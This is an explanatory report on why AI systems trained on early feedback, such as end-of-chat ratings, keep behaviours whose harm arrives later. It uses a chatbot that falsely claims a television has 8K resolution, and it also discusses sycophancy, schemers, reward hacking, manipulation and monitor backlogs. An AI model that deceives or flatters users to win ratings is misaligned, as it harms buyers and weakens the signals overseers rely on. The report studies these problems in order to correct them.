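# How long harmful behaviours last in AI systems selected by feedback when the harm comes late

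## What it means for feedback to select an AI system's behaviour

An AI system that learns from feedback tends to repeat behaviour that earned good feedback, including some that does harm later. For example, a customer who wants a television with 8K resolution asks a store's chatbot which of three models has it. None of them does, but the chatbot says that two do. The customer buys one of the two and, pleased, gives a high rating at the end of the chat. The television arrives some days later with a 4K screen.

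In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on end-of-chat feedback, and it made this kind of false 8K claim. In their test with human participants, the average rating of a chatbot trained that way fell from 3.74 out of 5 to 2.65 once buyers learned what they had bought. The early rating goes back into training and makes similar answers a little more likely for every later customer. How long the chatbot keeps exaggerating what televisions can do then depends on when, if ever, the buyers' disappointment reaches the people or programs that adjust it.

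### How feedback changes a model

A language model is a program that continues text. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine the probability of each possible answer to a prompt, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, something scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

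Another program can often score arithmetic or computer code, but no program can check whether advice was good, so developers use human judgement, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic steps. Developers first train a model that can follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, commonly by showing people two answers and asking which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher.

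In a standard design, the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model gives each answer a number *r*, and the fitting procedure picks the numbers so that

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

comes as close as possible to the choices people made. An answer that scores one point above its rival should win about 73% of the time. The formula has no term for the screen that arrives in the box. If people who have not yet seen the screen prefer the confident answer, the confident answer gets the higher *r*, and the honest one ("none of these has 8K") gets the lower. Since RLHF also teaches a model which responses to avoid, as Lambert points out, training can push the honest answer down while it pushes the false one up. He calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". A proxy signal, in this sense, is a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants, such as a user rating or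 time spent.

Timing enters through the sum that the training program uses. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay of January 2026 from an AI safety research organisation, gives the textbook version: basic policy-gradient methods reinforce an action at time *t* in proportion to its return,

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

where each *r* is now a reward at one time step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the later ones. The sum runs to the end of the episode, which the essay defines as the set of actions that share a reward. Language-model training usually has a single reward at the end of each episode. A television that the customer sends back two weeks later contributes no term to the sum, whatever the value of γ.

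Feedback continues to shape an AI system's behaviour after release. Developers show two versions to different groups of users and keep the one that does better (an A/B test). They rewrite the standing instructions that a model receives. Users ask for another answer or leave for a rival product, and a system with a memory keeps notes on what pleased them. Some of this feedback also changes the model's weights. An April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal, according to an OpenAI account quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The update made the model too flattering, although OpenAI said its A/B tests had suggested that users who tried it liked it. Deployment-time selection means all selection by feedback after release, whether of models, prompts, memories or outputs, and whether by users, product tests, developers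 or the market. A feedback-selected system is any AI system whose behaviours become more or less common according to feedback on their results, through training or deployment-time selection.

### Patterns that cause their own selection

Redwood Research's behavioral selection model is a general account of what survives this process. It applies to any pattern inside a model that makes certain actions likely, such as a habit of confident claims, or a goal. A causal graph links the pattern to its actions, the actions to the reward, and the reward to both the changes in the weights and the decision to release the model. Those two outcomes together determine how much the pattern will influence the deployed system. A pattern gains influence if the effects of its actions, traced through the graph, increase that influence. The developer's intentions matter only through what the developer actually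 rewards and releases. In the shopping case, the confident claim leads to a high rating, which changes the weights so that the model makes more confident claims. The claim also leads to the customer's disappointment, but that disappointment never affects the weights.

Systems with quite different motivations can earn equally good feedback. *Fitness-Seekers* describes systems that pursue reward or selection for its own sake, "schemers" that want influence to serve some further goal, and kludges, which are collections of narrower drives that together produce well-rewarded behaviour. All of them behave in nearly the same way during training, so they get nearly the same feedback, and which one emerges depends on other things, such as how simple each is for training to produce. The essay also mentions rote habits, such as hard-coding the expected answer to a faulty test, and a habit of this kind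 is enough to explain the shopping chatbot's behaviour.

Raymond Douglas, who studies agency and optimisation at the research group ACS, makes a related distinction in *Optimisation*. When something is very good at reaching an outcome, its behaviour may be guided by predictions about how to reach it, as when a hacker finds a way into a secure system. Or some process may have selected the behaviour because it reached the outcome, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic. Among AI examples, Douglas counts a program that searches ahead through the moves of Connect Four as prediction, and gradient descent on Atari games as selection. (Gradient descent is the usual method of adjusting weights, by small steps in whatever direction improves the score.) He also allows for mixtures, such as AlphaZero, a game-playing program that trains on the results of its own look-ahead.

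He lists errors that people make when they mistake a selected behaviour for a predicted one. They expect it to carry over to new situations better than it does, assume that somebody or something intended the result, and underestimate how much search went into it because they see little computation.

The chatbot's false claim about the television does not show that it intended to deceive, because selection on ratings is enough to explain the claim. Wording that affirmed the feature won comparisons, and wording that denied it lost them. No step in that process requires the model to represent the buyer's later regret or to plan to give the buyer a false belief. A customer who discovers that the screen is 4K, despite what the chatbot said, will probably conclude that it lied to make the sale. Some evidence supports that reading. Liang and colleagues gave their chatbot the correct specifications,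 so ignorance does not explain the false claim, and they describe the model as deceiving the user. But the behaviour can arise and persist without any intention to deceive, and the lack of intention does not make it end sooner, because the ratings stay just as high.

A search for bad intentions could therefore find none while the harm continues. Douglas makes a similar point about AI personas that spread from one system to another: even if people become good at screening out malice and overt deception, selection will still favour benign intentions and sincere beliefs that happen to replicate well. He is very unsure how far his comparison with cultural selection holds. He also leaves open how much sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, comes from selection and how much from something more like pursuit of a goal. As commenters on his essay noted, selection can also produce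 predictors. Evolution did so with animal brains.

### Whether gradient descent selects anything

One commenter doubted that gradient descent counts as selection. Selection, in the ordinary sense, needs a population that varies, a step that removes some of its members, and a next generation with more of whatever survived. Gradient descent makes small changes to a single set of weights. The commenter found no pool of candidates in it, no acceptance or rejection, and no real competition.

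The reply in the same thread was that each update can be treated as a choice among all the small steps the weights might take, with the step chosen according to the local slope of the score. Evolution and gradient descent both work locally, with almost no foresight, in an enormous space of possible designs. The replier granted that they differ in how new variants arise and how successful ones are promoted. Steven Frank, in the journal *Entropy*, expresses the resemblance mathematically by writing the change in a system's parameters as Δθ = Mf + b + ξ, where *f* is the slope of performance, *M* rescales the step, *b* adds momentum or a shift in the frame of reference, and ξ is noise. He recovers natural selection and gradient descent as special cases. His equation also covers Newton's method and Bayesian updating, so knowing that a training run fits it helps rather little in predicting what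 that run will do.

A more direct answer is that much current reinforcement learning does have a pool of candidates, namely the answers. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, draws several answers to the same prompt and scores each against the group's average. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares the result to the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory,

dp_i/dt = p_i (f_i − f̄)

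in which a type with share p_i grows when its fitness f_i exceeds the population average f̄ and shrinks when it falls below. For the simplest case, one prompt with good and bad answers, the paper gives a modified form for the share *p* of bad ones:

dp/dt = −η [p(1 − p)]² (f_good − f_bad)

Here *p* is the share of answers that overstate the television, η sets the speed, and each *f* is the average normalised score of one kind of answer. While honest answers score higher, *p* falls. If raters score the overstatement higher, the last bracket turns negative and *p* rises by the same mechanism.

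For a given gap in scores, the squared term makes a behaviour's share change about 640 times more slowly at 1% or 99% than at 50%. In this model, a behaviour that has almost taken over is therefore as slow to start declining as it was to start spreading. Real training involves many prompts that influence one another, so the exact figure means little, but the slow change at both extremes seems worth remembering.

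How strongly the answers in a group compete depends on the reward. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) considers rewards that depend on the other answers in the group, such as a bonus for being different. In a group of *K* answers, the GRPO update gives an answer's effect on the other answers' rewards a weight of −1/(K − 1), whereas the true gradient would give it a weight of +1. An answer then gains by lowering the others' scores, which the paper calls a zero-sum tournament. If each answer earns its reward independently, that effect is zero, and the answers compete only through comparison with an average.

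The objection is weaker after release, because several versions of a product run side by side and developers retire some of them. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models the deployed copies of a model family, or the successive versions of an agent's configuration, as a population in which selection favours whatever makes the population grow in the long run.

### Late, indirect and missing feedback

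Selection by feedback removes a harmful behaviour only if the harm lowers the feedback. In the shopping case, the harm can fail to lower it for separate reasons.

The complaint may be accurate but arrive after the chat has already been used in training. OpenAI's first explanation of the flattering GPT-4o update, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), described this kind of problem. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully allowed for how users' interactions change over time. Waiting longer would help, but it would slow learning and make credit assignment harder, which means working out which earlier action caused a later result. If a customer returns a television, the fault could lie with the chatbot, the manufacturer's listing or the warehouse that packed the wrong box.

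Feedback is indirect when it measures a proxy signal. Waiting longer before measuring the proxy does not by itself fix this. A store that rewarded its chatbot for sales could wait a year before counting them and still favour overstatement if few customers returned their televisions. The end-of-chat rating has a further weakness, which is central to Liang and colleagues' analysis. It depends on what the customer expects to happen, and the chatbot's answer shapes that expectation. A system can therefore raise such a proxy without improving the outcome it is meant to track.

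Feedback may also be absent because the harmed person never reports the harm. Some buyers will never notice the difference between 4K and 8K, and others will notice but not think it worth an email. A customer whom the chatbot wrongly talked out of a suitable television will never find out, and a rival shop that lost the sale because it described its stock honestly has no way to rate the chatbot. The size of this group is hard to estimate because its members leave no record. Waiting longer or giving customers a better questionnaire would still miss some of them, so somebody has to check the chatbot's claims.

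### Measuring the delay

Four lengths of time describe how a late harm plays out. Some invented dates for the shopping case will keep them apart. The chatbot first makes the false 8K claim on 1 March. The store accepts ratings until 2 March. The television arrives on 8 March. Returns pile up in a warehouse database until 30 April, when an analyst matches them to the chat logs and the developer begins to mark such answers down. Meanwhile the behaviour's share, the fraction of relevant outputs that show it, has climbed from 1% to 30%. Retraining brings it under 2% on 30 May. (For a behaviour that differs between products, the share can also mean the fraction of systems in use that show it.)

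- Harm latency is the time between a behaviour and the appearance of the harm it causes: seven days.
- The feedback window is the period after a behaviour within which its results can still affect the feedback: one day.
- The blind period runs from the behaviour's first use until evidence of its harm begins to count against it: 60 days.
- The correction lag runs from the first use until the share falls back below a stated level, here 2%: 90 days.

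Harm latency and the feedback window apply to each answer. If the latency is longer than the window, as it is here, the ratings cannot reflect the harm, however many are collected. The blind period and the correction lag apply to the behaviour as a whole, and they can differ greatly from the latency. The buyer was disappointed with the television after a week, but the 60-day blind period continued for another 53 days, while the evidence was in a database that nobody had connected to the chatbot. A tester who checked the chatbot's answers against the specification sheet on 3 March could have ended the blind period before the first delivery.

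Retraining took up the last 30 days of the correction lag. How long this took depends on how far the share had climbed and on the level chosen; at 10%, the lag would have been shorter. Where there is no feedback and nobody checks, the harm does not end either period. The overstatement then lasts until something unrelated removes it, such as the store switching to a different model that has not learned the same behaviour.

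## How long correction takes: a model with numbers

The 90-day correction lag in the television example has five stages. First, the harm has to appear (harm latency). Somebody then has to notice it (detection), connect it to the AI system rather than another cause (attribution), and decide to act (decision). Finally, the behaviour has to disappear from the system's outputs (removal). In the store, detection and attribution took 53 of the 90 days, and the decision was immediate. The blind period ends with the decision, and removal makes up the rest of the correction lag.

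The stages can overlap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a similar sequence for interventions (detect, understand, decide, intervene) and points out that a warning sign can trigger automatic limits or a precautionary shutdown before anyone understands the problem. A store could take its chatbot offline when product returns jump, and work out afterwards whether the chatbot caused the increase.

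### What lengthens each stage

Harm latency depends mostly on the kind of harm. The harm from ordering the wrong screen appears on delivery, while the harm from bad pension advice may take decades to appear. Medicines give some idea of the range. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found that, for slimming drugs later withdrawn from the market, the median time from launch to the first published report of harm was 5.5 years for heart damage and 15 years for drug abuse. These figures overstate the latency because they include the time it took a doctor to notice a case and write it up.

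Rare harms take longer to detect, especially when the victims live far apart and each blames bad luck. Detection often depends on people speaking up, which they will not do if they do not know that anything has gone wrong. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes a program that sorts social media posts about harm from AI. It can find a harm as soon as affected people post about it, whereas experts take months or years to revise their lists of known harms.

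The operator may also be monitoring the wrong thing. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) covers 50 failures of deployed systems, 36 from public records and 14 composites of private cases, and sorts them by how they were discovered. Of the public failures, 53% were silent, meaning that only an audit, a complaint or a manual review revealed them, weeks to months later. Overloaded servers took minutes or hours to detect, unannounced changes in a provider's model took from a day to several weeks, and faults in the evaluation itself took months. The sample is small, was collected by a single researcher, and can only include failures that somebody eventually found.

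Bajaj also separates failures that no available signal could reveal from failures that a known monitor would have caught if anyone had installed it. The store had both the returns and the chat logs, so a monitor that joined the two would have caught the failure.

Adding monitors can shift the backlog to human review without reducing it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at the AI company Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of its internal agents' work each week. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flags, and people then review about 50 of the transcripts, or one in 2,000. Late harm is also hard to spot in a transcript, because a polite, confident claim about 8K resolution looks like good service.

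Attribution takes longest when the harm has other plausible causes, especially if it was common before the AI system existed, as debt and loneliness were. It can also go badly wrong, as it did outside AI with the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which Bajaj includes in the collection. The system ran from 1999 and produced false shortages in branch accounts. The harm was visible for years, but the authorities blamed the sub-postmasters who ran the branches. More than 700 of them were wrongfully prosecuted because the auditors treated the system's output as the truth.

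Decisions are slow when the operator benefits from the behaviour. A server outage costs the operator money from its first minute. A behaviour with a late harm has spread precisely because it did well on ratings or sales, so the operator must give some of those up, usually on evidence that looks thin beside them. Drug regulators face a comparable choice. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, measured the median time from the first published report of a harmful reaction to the first withdrawal at six years, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. Reports came sooner for newer drugs, but a quicker report did not go with quicker action afterwards. Waiting does not seem to have bought much certainty either: in 71% of cases, the best evidence before the withdrawal was still a handful of case reports.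 (The study covers only drugs that some country did withdraw. A harmful drug that stayed on sale everywhere would not appear in it.)

Removal takes longer when many copies are in use and different people control them. Of the 462 medicines, 43 were withdrawn worldwide and 179 in only one country. A company that hosts its own model can change it for every user at once, but it cannot change copies that others have downloaded. Older versions inside customers' products and notes in an agent's memory may each need to be corrected separately.

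How long correction takes also depends on the method. Bang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied question-answering systems that look up documents before they answer. They use "correction lag" more narrowly than this report does, for the time between someone supplying a correction and the system's answers consistently reflecting it. Their method stores each correction and looks it up when a similar question arrives, so it works almost at once. It raised the average score on three sets of questions from 52.6 to 62.3. The retraining method they compared it with raised the score from 52.5 to 57.3 after a delay, and performance dropped sharply when they cut the number of training steps to shorten that delay.

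The test questions reworded the questions that the corrections answered, so the experiment shows how to remove a particular error. Corrections for a general habit, such as overstating what products can do, would be harder to look up. Stored corrections also need to be right. When three-quarters of them contained wrong answers, the score on one question set fell from 49.2 to 37.2.

### A model of growth and decline

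A small model shows how these delays combine. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any real system. Let *x* be the behaviour's share. During the blind period, of length τ, good early feedback makes the share grow:

dx/dt = b·x(1 − x)

The rate *b* measures how strongly early feedback favours the behaviour. The factor x(1 − x) again makes change slowest near 0% and 100%. Once the evidence of harm begins to count, it pushes the other way at a rate *c*. The early feedback does not stop, since customers are as pleased at the end of the chat as they ever were. The share therefore shrinks only at the difference between the two rates:

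dx/dt = −(c − b)·x(1 − x)

The solution is simplest in terms of the odds, x/(1 − x). They grow by a factor of e^(bτ) during the blind period and afterwards shrink by a factor of e^(c − b) each week. The share is back where it started at time *T*, when the shrinking has cancelled the growth, that is, when bτ = (c − b)(T − τ). This gives

T = τ·c/(c − b)

Suppose that the behaviour starts at 1% of answers, that b = 0.2 and c = 0.3 a week, and that the blind period lasts 26 weeks.

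| Week | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 13 | 12% |
| 26 | 65% |
| 39 | 33% |
| 52 | 12% |
| 65 | 4% |
| 78 | 1% |

The share peaks near 65% and doesn't return to 1% until week 78, so a blind period of half a year leads to a year and a half of the behaviour. Each extra week in the blind period adds three weeks to the correction lag. A developer willing to accept a share of 10% would reach it at about week 54.

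Total exposure, the area under the curve, matters more to the people harmed than the peak does. It is

c/(b(c − b)) · ln((1 − x_start)/(1 − x_peak))

which comes to about 15.5 weeks here, as much as if every answer had shown the behaviour for 15.5 weeks. About 5.2 of those weeks fall before the evidence begins to count and 10.3 after. The later part is always *b/c* of the total, in this case two thirds. Most of the harm, then, comes from answers that the system gives after the developer has accepted the evidence and begun to correct it.

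Harms appear later than the answers that cause them. Suppose that harm latency accounts for 20 of the 26 weeks. By week 26, the system has given a third of the harmful answers it will ever give, but only harms from the first six weeks of answers have appeared, and these make up less than 1% of the eventual total. New harms then become more frequent until week 46, by which time the share of harmful answers has fallen to about 20%. A developer who judged the correction by weekly complaints would see them rise for 20 weeks while the correction was working, and might well abandon it.

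Harms from past answers also keep appearing for one latency after removal, here until week 98. Only about 4% of the total appears in that period, because the share was already low in the final weeks of removal. If the developer had instead withdrawn the chatbot at week 26, nearly all the harm from the first half-year would have appeared after the withdrawal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that stopping the source of a harm can leave its earlier consequences in place.

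The formula for *T* has a solution only if *c* is greater than *b*. If the two are equal, the share stays at 65%. If *c* is smaller, the behaviour keeps spreading, though more slowly than before, even though everyone now has the evidence. In both cases selection alone never corrects the behaviour, and somebody has to intervene, for example by rolling back to an earlier version. When *c* is only slightly larger than *b*, correction is very slow. At c = 0.21, the share takes 546 weeks, more than ten years, to return to 1%. A small *c* seems plausible, because every satisfied customer can leave a rating, few disappointed ones write in, and the training method may give later results less weight.

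### How many users it takes to see a rare harm

In the model, the evidence arrives at a fixed date, which hides the cost of getting it. Suppose that one harm per 10,000 users occurs anyway and that a chatbot's behaviour raises this to two. The developer gives one version to one group of users and a different version to another group, and counts. A standard formula gives the number of users that each group needs:

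n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of harm. The 1.96 holds the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

*Quality of medicines in southern Togo* used this formula to plan a comparison of licensed pharmacies with informal vendors. The researchers expected 10% of the pharmacies' medicines and 40% of the vendors' to fall outside specification, so they needed only 29 samples from each. For harm rates of two and one per 10,000, the formula gives about 235,000 users per group, and the conclusion would still depend on distinguishing about 47 harmed people in one group from about 24 in the other.

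*Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) gives a rule of thumb for the number of users needed, n = 16σ²/θ², where σ² is the variance within a group and θ is the difference to detect. With the average variance of the two groups, the rule gives nearly the same answer, 240,000. For a given variance, detecting half the difference takes four times as many users.

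The developer must then follow these users and keep them on the same version for the whole harm latency. If 5,000 people join each group per day, filling the groups takes 47 days. A latency of 20 weeks, counted from the day the last user joins, brings the total to about 27 weeks, slightly more than the blind period in the example above. If only one harmed user in ten reports the harm, each group must grow to 2.35 million people.

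If only a tenth of one version's answers show the behaviour, the extra harm falls to about 0.1 per 10,000 users, and a comparison between versions needs roughly 16 million users in each group. Such a comparison is therefore almost useless while the behaviour is rare and could be corrected quickly, and it becomes practical only once the behaviour is common. The developer could avoid this problem by comparing users who received the behaviour with users who did not. However, somebody would already have to suspect the behaviour and know how to find it in the logs, and the two sets of users may differ in other ways.

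### When the test signal and the true value differ

With indirect feedback, evidence of harm may never enter the selection, and then more time does not help. Eicher (2026) simulated this case in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers. The test signal measures how much the belief helps the model pass an evaluation, and the true value measures how much good or harm the belief does in the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative, although nothing in the simulation intends to deceive.

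Every generation of models takes a test, and each question activates some of their beliefs. A model's score is roughly the average signal of its activated beliefs. Models with higher scores are more likely to become parents of the next generation, and a parameter β sets how strongly the score affects that likelihood. In the simplest version, the children are exact copies of their parents. The true value never affects which models reproduce.

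*Evolution of Alignment and Values*, Eicher's earlier draft, lists the settings, though the final version may have changed them a little. There were 300 models, each with 50 beliefs from a pool of 3,000, and every run lasted 100 generations. Eicher tried eight correlations between signal and true value (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1) and ran each 50 times.

The final test score was nearly the same at every correlation, between about 0.39 and 0.43, so an evaluator who saw only the scores could not have told a perfect test from a worthless one. The true value rose from about zero with no correlation to 0.40 with a perfect one, and the proportion of deceptive beliefs fell from 35% to none. Before any selection, that proportion is 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π, where ρ is the correlation, so the runs without correlation began at 25%. Selection raised it to 35% because it favoured beliefs with a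 good signal, and half of those were harmful by chance. Even at a correlation of 0.8, some deceptive beliefs became fixed (spread through the whole population), and the number varied from run to run.

Stronger selection changed the speed much more than the result. Across settings of β from 1 to 15, the final proportion of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19% and 21%, but at 15 the population settled almost immediately. If this model is right, a developer who relies more heavily on a flawed test would reach about the same proportion of deceptive beliefs sooner.

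A later version draws the beliefs from a benign, a neutral and a deceptive cluster. When 10% of the initial beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, 32% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive, which Eicher calls troubling. Most of that increase seems to come from how deceptive beliefs are counted, because Eicher's definition also covers the many beliefs in the neutral cluster that have a good signal and a slightly negative value. With the draft's cluster widths, and the other two clusters equal in size, about 27% of all beliefs would meet the definition before any selection.

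Mutation, which swaps a few beliefs at random in each generation, had a more worrying effect. Under the strongest selection, it raised the final test score from 0.70 to 0.96 because new variants gave selection more ways to do well on the test, but the average true value stayed slightly below zero.

Eicher then tried several remedies. New questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs slightly lowered the average true value when used alone. An evaluator whose signal tracked true value better over time reduced deceptive beliefs but also lowered test scores, which Eicher regards as an economic cost. Combining both with mutation cut the proportion of deceptive beliefs by about nine percentage points and raised true value, with no significant loss of score. However, in the draft's settings, the combined run also had a better evaluator (with a target correlation of 0.95, against 0.9) and more frequent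 updates, so some of the gain may be due to those changes. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs.

The growth model's *c* is zero throughout this simulation, and the blind period never ends. A generation has no fixed length in weeks, so the results cannot be used to estimate how long a real system would take to go wrong. Eicher lists further simplifications: beliefs act independently of one another, their effects add together, and all evaluators are alike. No belief causes a disaster bad enough to get a model withdrawn.

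### What the growth model leaves out

Some of the growth model's simplifications matter less than they seem to. With the squared factor from *Rate or Fate?* and the same *b*, the share would still be close to 1% at week 26. *T* would still be 78 weeks, because the share would return along the same path at half the speed. The formula holds for any curve, provided that growth and decline have the same shape.

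A limited market causes more problems for the growth model. When only two types compete, the model has the same form as the replicator equation. *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”* (Tarnita and Traulsen, 2025) shows that this equation is reliable only if both types would grow equally fast without any interaction between them, or if the population can grow without limit. Otherwise the change in shares also depends on total numbers, and a type that the equation predicts will die out may survive alongside its rival. If two versions of a chatbot compete for a fixed number of customers, the overstating one could settle at a middle share and never return to 1%.

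The model also leaves out chance. A behaviour that appears in only a few answers may die out by luck before selection has much effect on it, or may spread by luck even though early feedback is neutral. The model covers one behaviour in one system, so it leaves out later AI systems that inherit the behaviour and start with a share well above 1%. It also treats every exposure as equally harmful, which is wrong for harms that build up in the same person over repeated conversations.

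The least realistic assumption is probably that *c* switches on at week 26 and then stays constant. Evidence usually accumulates as harms appear, and attention fades when they become rare. With a long latency, *c* would be weak while the behaviour was spreading and strongest some time after the behaviour peaked. *c* could also fade before the last few percent of the behaviour had gone, and *b*, which never stopped, would then make it grow again.

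## Why training on early feedback rewards behaviour that harms later

The growth model combined everything that makes good early feedback spread a behaviour into a single rate, *b*. In training, that rate comes from a calculation the program repeats for every answer. Working through the calculation for one answer shows where it leaves out late harm.

### From a rating to a change in the weights

Suppose that the shopping chatbot produces two answers to a question about 8K. One claims that the television has it and earns a rating of 5. The other admits that it does not and earns a 3. The program compares each rating with the average of 4 and changes the weights by

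Δθ = α(G − Ḡ) · ∇ log π(answer)

*G* is the return (the sum of the rewards within the episode), Ḡ is the average return, and α sets the size of the step. The last factor is the direction of weight change that makes that answer more probable. *G* − Ḡ is +1 for the false answer and −1 for the honest one, so the updates make the false answer more probable and the honest one less probable.

The customer's disappointment a week later adds nothing to *G*, because the episode ended with the chat. The update is therefore the same as if the screen had been 8K.

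A harm inside the episode is included in the return, but the program multiplies it by γ once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a loss of 100 that arrives 500 steps later counts as 100 × 0.99^500, or about 0.66. If the same action also brings an immediate gain of 1, its return is about +0.34, and training will reinforce the action if the average return is zero. The gain outweighs the loss at any delay longer than 458 steps.

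| Delay in steps | What a loss of 100 counts for at γ = 0.99 | At γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 99 |
| 100 | 37 | 90 |
| 500 | 0.66 | 61 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 37 |
| 5,000 | practically 0 | 0.67 |

Five hundred steps is less than a page of text if each step is a token (a word or part of one), but more than 16 months if each step is one day's conversation with the same user. Developers who train a model on single answers often set γ to 1, because the episodes are so short that discounting hardly matters. Training then leaves out later harm only if it comes after the episode ends.

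Making episodes longer and raising γ brings the late loss back into the sum, but it also brings in everything else that happens in the meantime. Suppose that an action gains 1 at once and loses 2 after 500 steps, and that unrelated events add noise with a variance of 1 at every step. With γ at 1, the net effect is correctly counted as −1, but the noise has a variance of 500. By the earlier rule of thumb, n = 16σ²/θ², it takes about 8,000 episodes of each kind to tell this action from a harmless one, compared with 16 if there were only a single step of noise. Lowering γ to 0.99 cuts the variance to about 50, but it also shrinks the late loss to 0.01, so the program wrongly learns that the action is good, and learns it sooner.

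In practice, training has been difficult even at much shorter horizons. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tried conversations of up to ten steps. Training was so unstable that the models became no more harmful than with one or two steps. The researchers attributed this to their method being a weak optimiser, and they expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve. Summing rewards over more steps helps only if the later rewards measure something better than approval, because additional approval ratings give the model more ratings to influence.

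In a long episode, it is also unclear which action caused the loss. *HINT-SD* (2026) addresses this problem for agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps. After a failed run, an analyser picks out the turn that seems responsible and writes feedback for it. Giving the feedback at that turn helped more than giving the same feedback from the start, and the responsible turns were spread across the run. The agents also learned more from written explanations than from raw output from the environment. This method requires a complete record of the run, including the failure, but the television customer's chat log contains no failure.

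### What it costs to wait

A developer could avoid early ratings and update the model only when the real outcome arrives. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) worked out how much this delay increases regret, which is the total reward of the best fixed choice minus the learner's own total reward. A successful learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions, *n*, so its average regret per decision approaches zero.

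The price depends on how the outcomes arise. In a stochastic problem, each outcome is an independent random draw from the same distribution, and delay adds to regret:

R(n) ≤ R′(n) + O(m)

R′ is the bound without delay, and *m* is the largest number of decisions awaiting feedback at any one time. In an adversarial problem, outcomes can change over time in any way at all, and delay multiplies regret:

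R(n) ≤ (1 + m) · R′(n/(1 + m))

(With random delays, *m* in this formula is an expected value.)

The second bound comes from running many copies of an ordinary algorithm. Each copy makes one decision and stays idle until its feedback arrives, while other copies make the next decisions. Each copy therefore has its feedback before it decides again, but it learns from only a fraction of the data. A chatbot that gives 1,000 answers a day and gets each outcome after seven days needs 7,001 copies, and in a year each copy has about 52 answers to learn from. If regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of decisions, this delay multiplies the bound by √7,001, or about 84.

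In the stochastic case, the same delay adds a one-time regret of about 7,000 answers, out of 365,000 answers in the year. If the harm took 20 weeks to appear, the added regret would be 140,000 answers.

Later work has improved the adversarial result. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives the optimal bound as √(TK) + √D, up to constants, for *T* decisions among *K* options with a total delay of *D*. The separate delay term, √D, still keeps growing if feedback on every answer takes seven days to arrive, because *D* then grows with *T*. A deployed chatbot probably falls between the stochastic and adversarial cases, since customers want much the same things from one month to the next while the products and the competition change.

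These results are fairly reassuring about delay by itself. Delay slows learning, sometimes greatly, but the average loss still approaches zero, and nothing pushes the learner towards the harmful choice. But the learner in the theory has two advantages that the store's developer lacks. Each piece of feedback is labelled with the time of the decision it belongs to, so there is no need to work out which decision caused it. Each decision also produces a single feedback value that arrives all at once. In the store, a television sale produces a high rating today and perhaps a return next week, and a program that trains on the rating treats it as the final result.

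The customer can give a rating early because it is based on a prediction of the outcome. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of training language models for users' well-being, says that preference labels from single sessions are cheap to collect and easy to optimise. It argues that these labels give too much weight to quick emotional relief and smooth conversation, and too little to results that take longer to appear.

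### Foresight and hindsight

Liang and colleagues define the difference formally. The *foresight value* is the utility the user should expect if what they believe about the world after a chat is right. The *hindsight value* is the expected utility according to a world model, a program that predicts what will happen without access to the chat.

An example with invented numbers shows why feedback based on hindsight is harder to manipulate. Suppose a television that meets the customer's requirement is worth 1, one that fails it is worth −1, and no purchase is worth 0. After the false claim, the customer is 90% sure that the screen is 8K, so buying it has a foresight value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The honest answer leads to no purchase and a value of 0, so feedback based on foresight favours the false claim. A world model with the specification sheet gives the purchase a hindsight value of −1, so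 feedback based on hindsight favours the honest answer.

This works even if the world model is inaccurate. If it wrongly gave the set a 30% chance of being 8K, the purchase would have a hindsight value of −0.4. The chatbot would still gain nothing by exaggerating, because no wording in the chat can raise that value. This is the main idea behind Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A program simulates the user's decision and its outcome, and the evaluator gives feedback only after learning that outcome.

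They also prove a limit on how much a short hindsight can miss. If the evaluator learns about the first *N* steps after the chat, the estimated difference in utility between two versions of the AI is off by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

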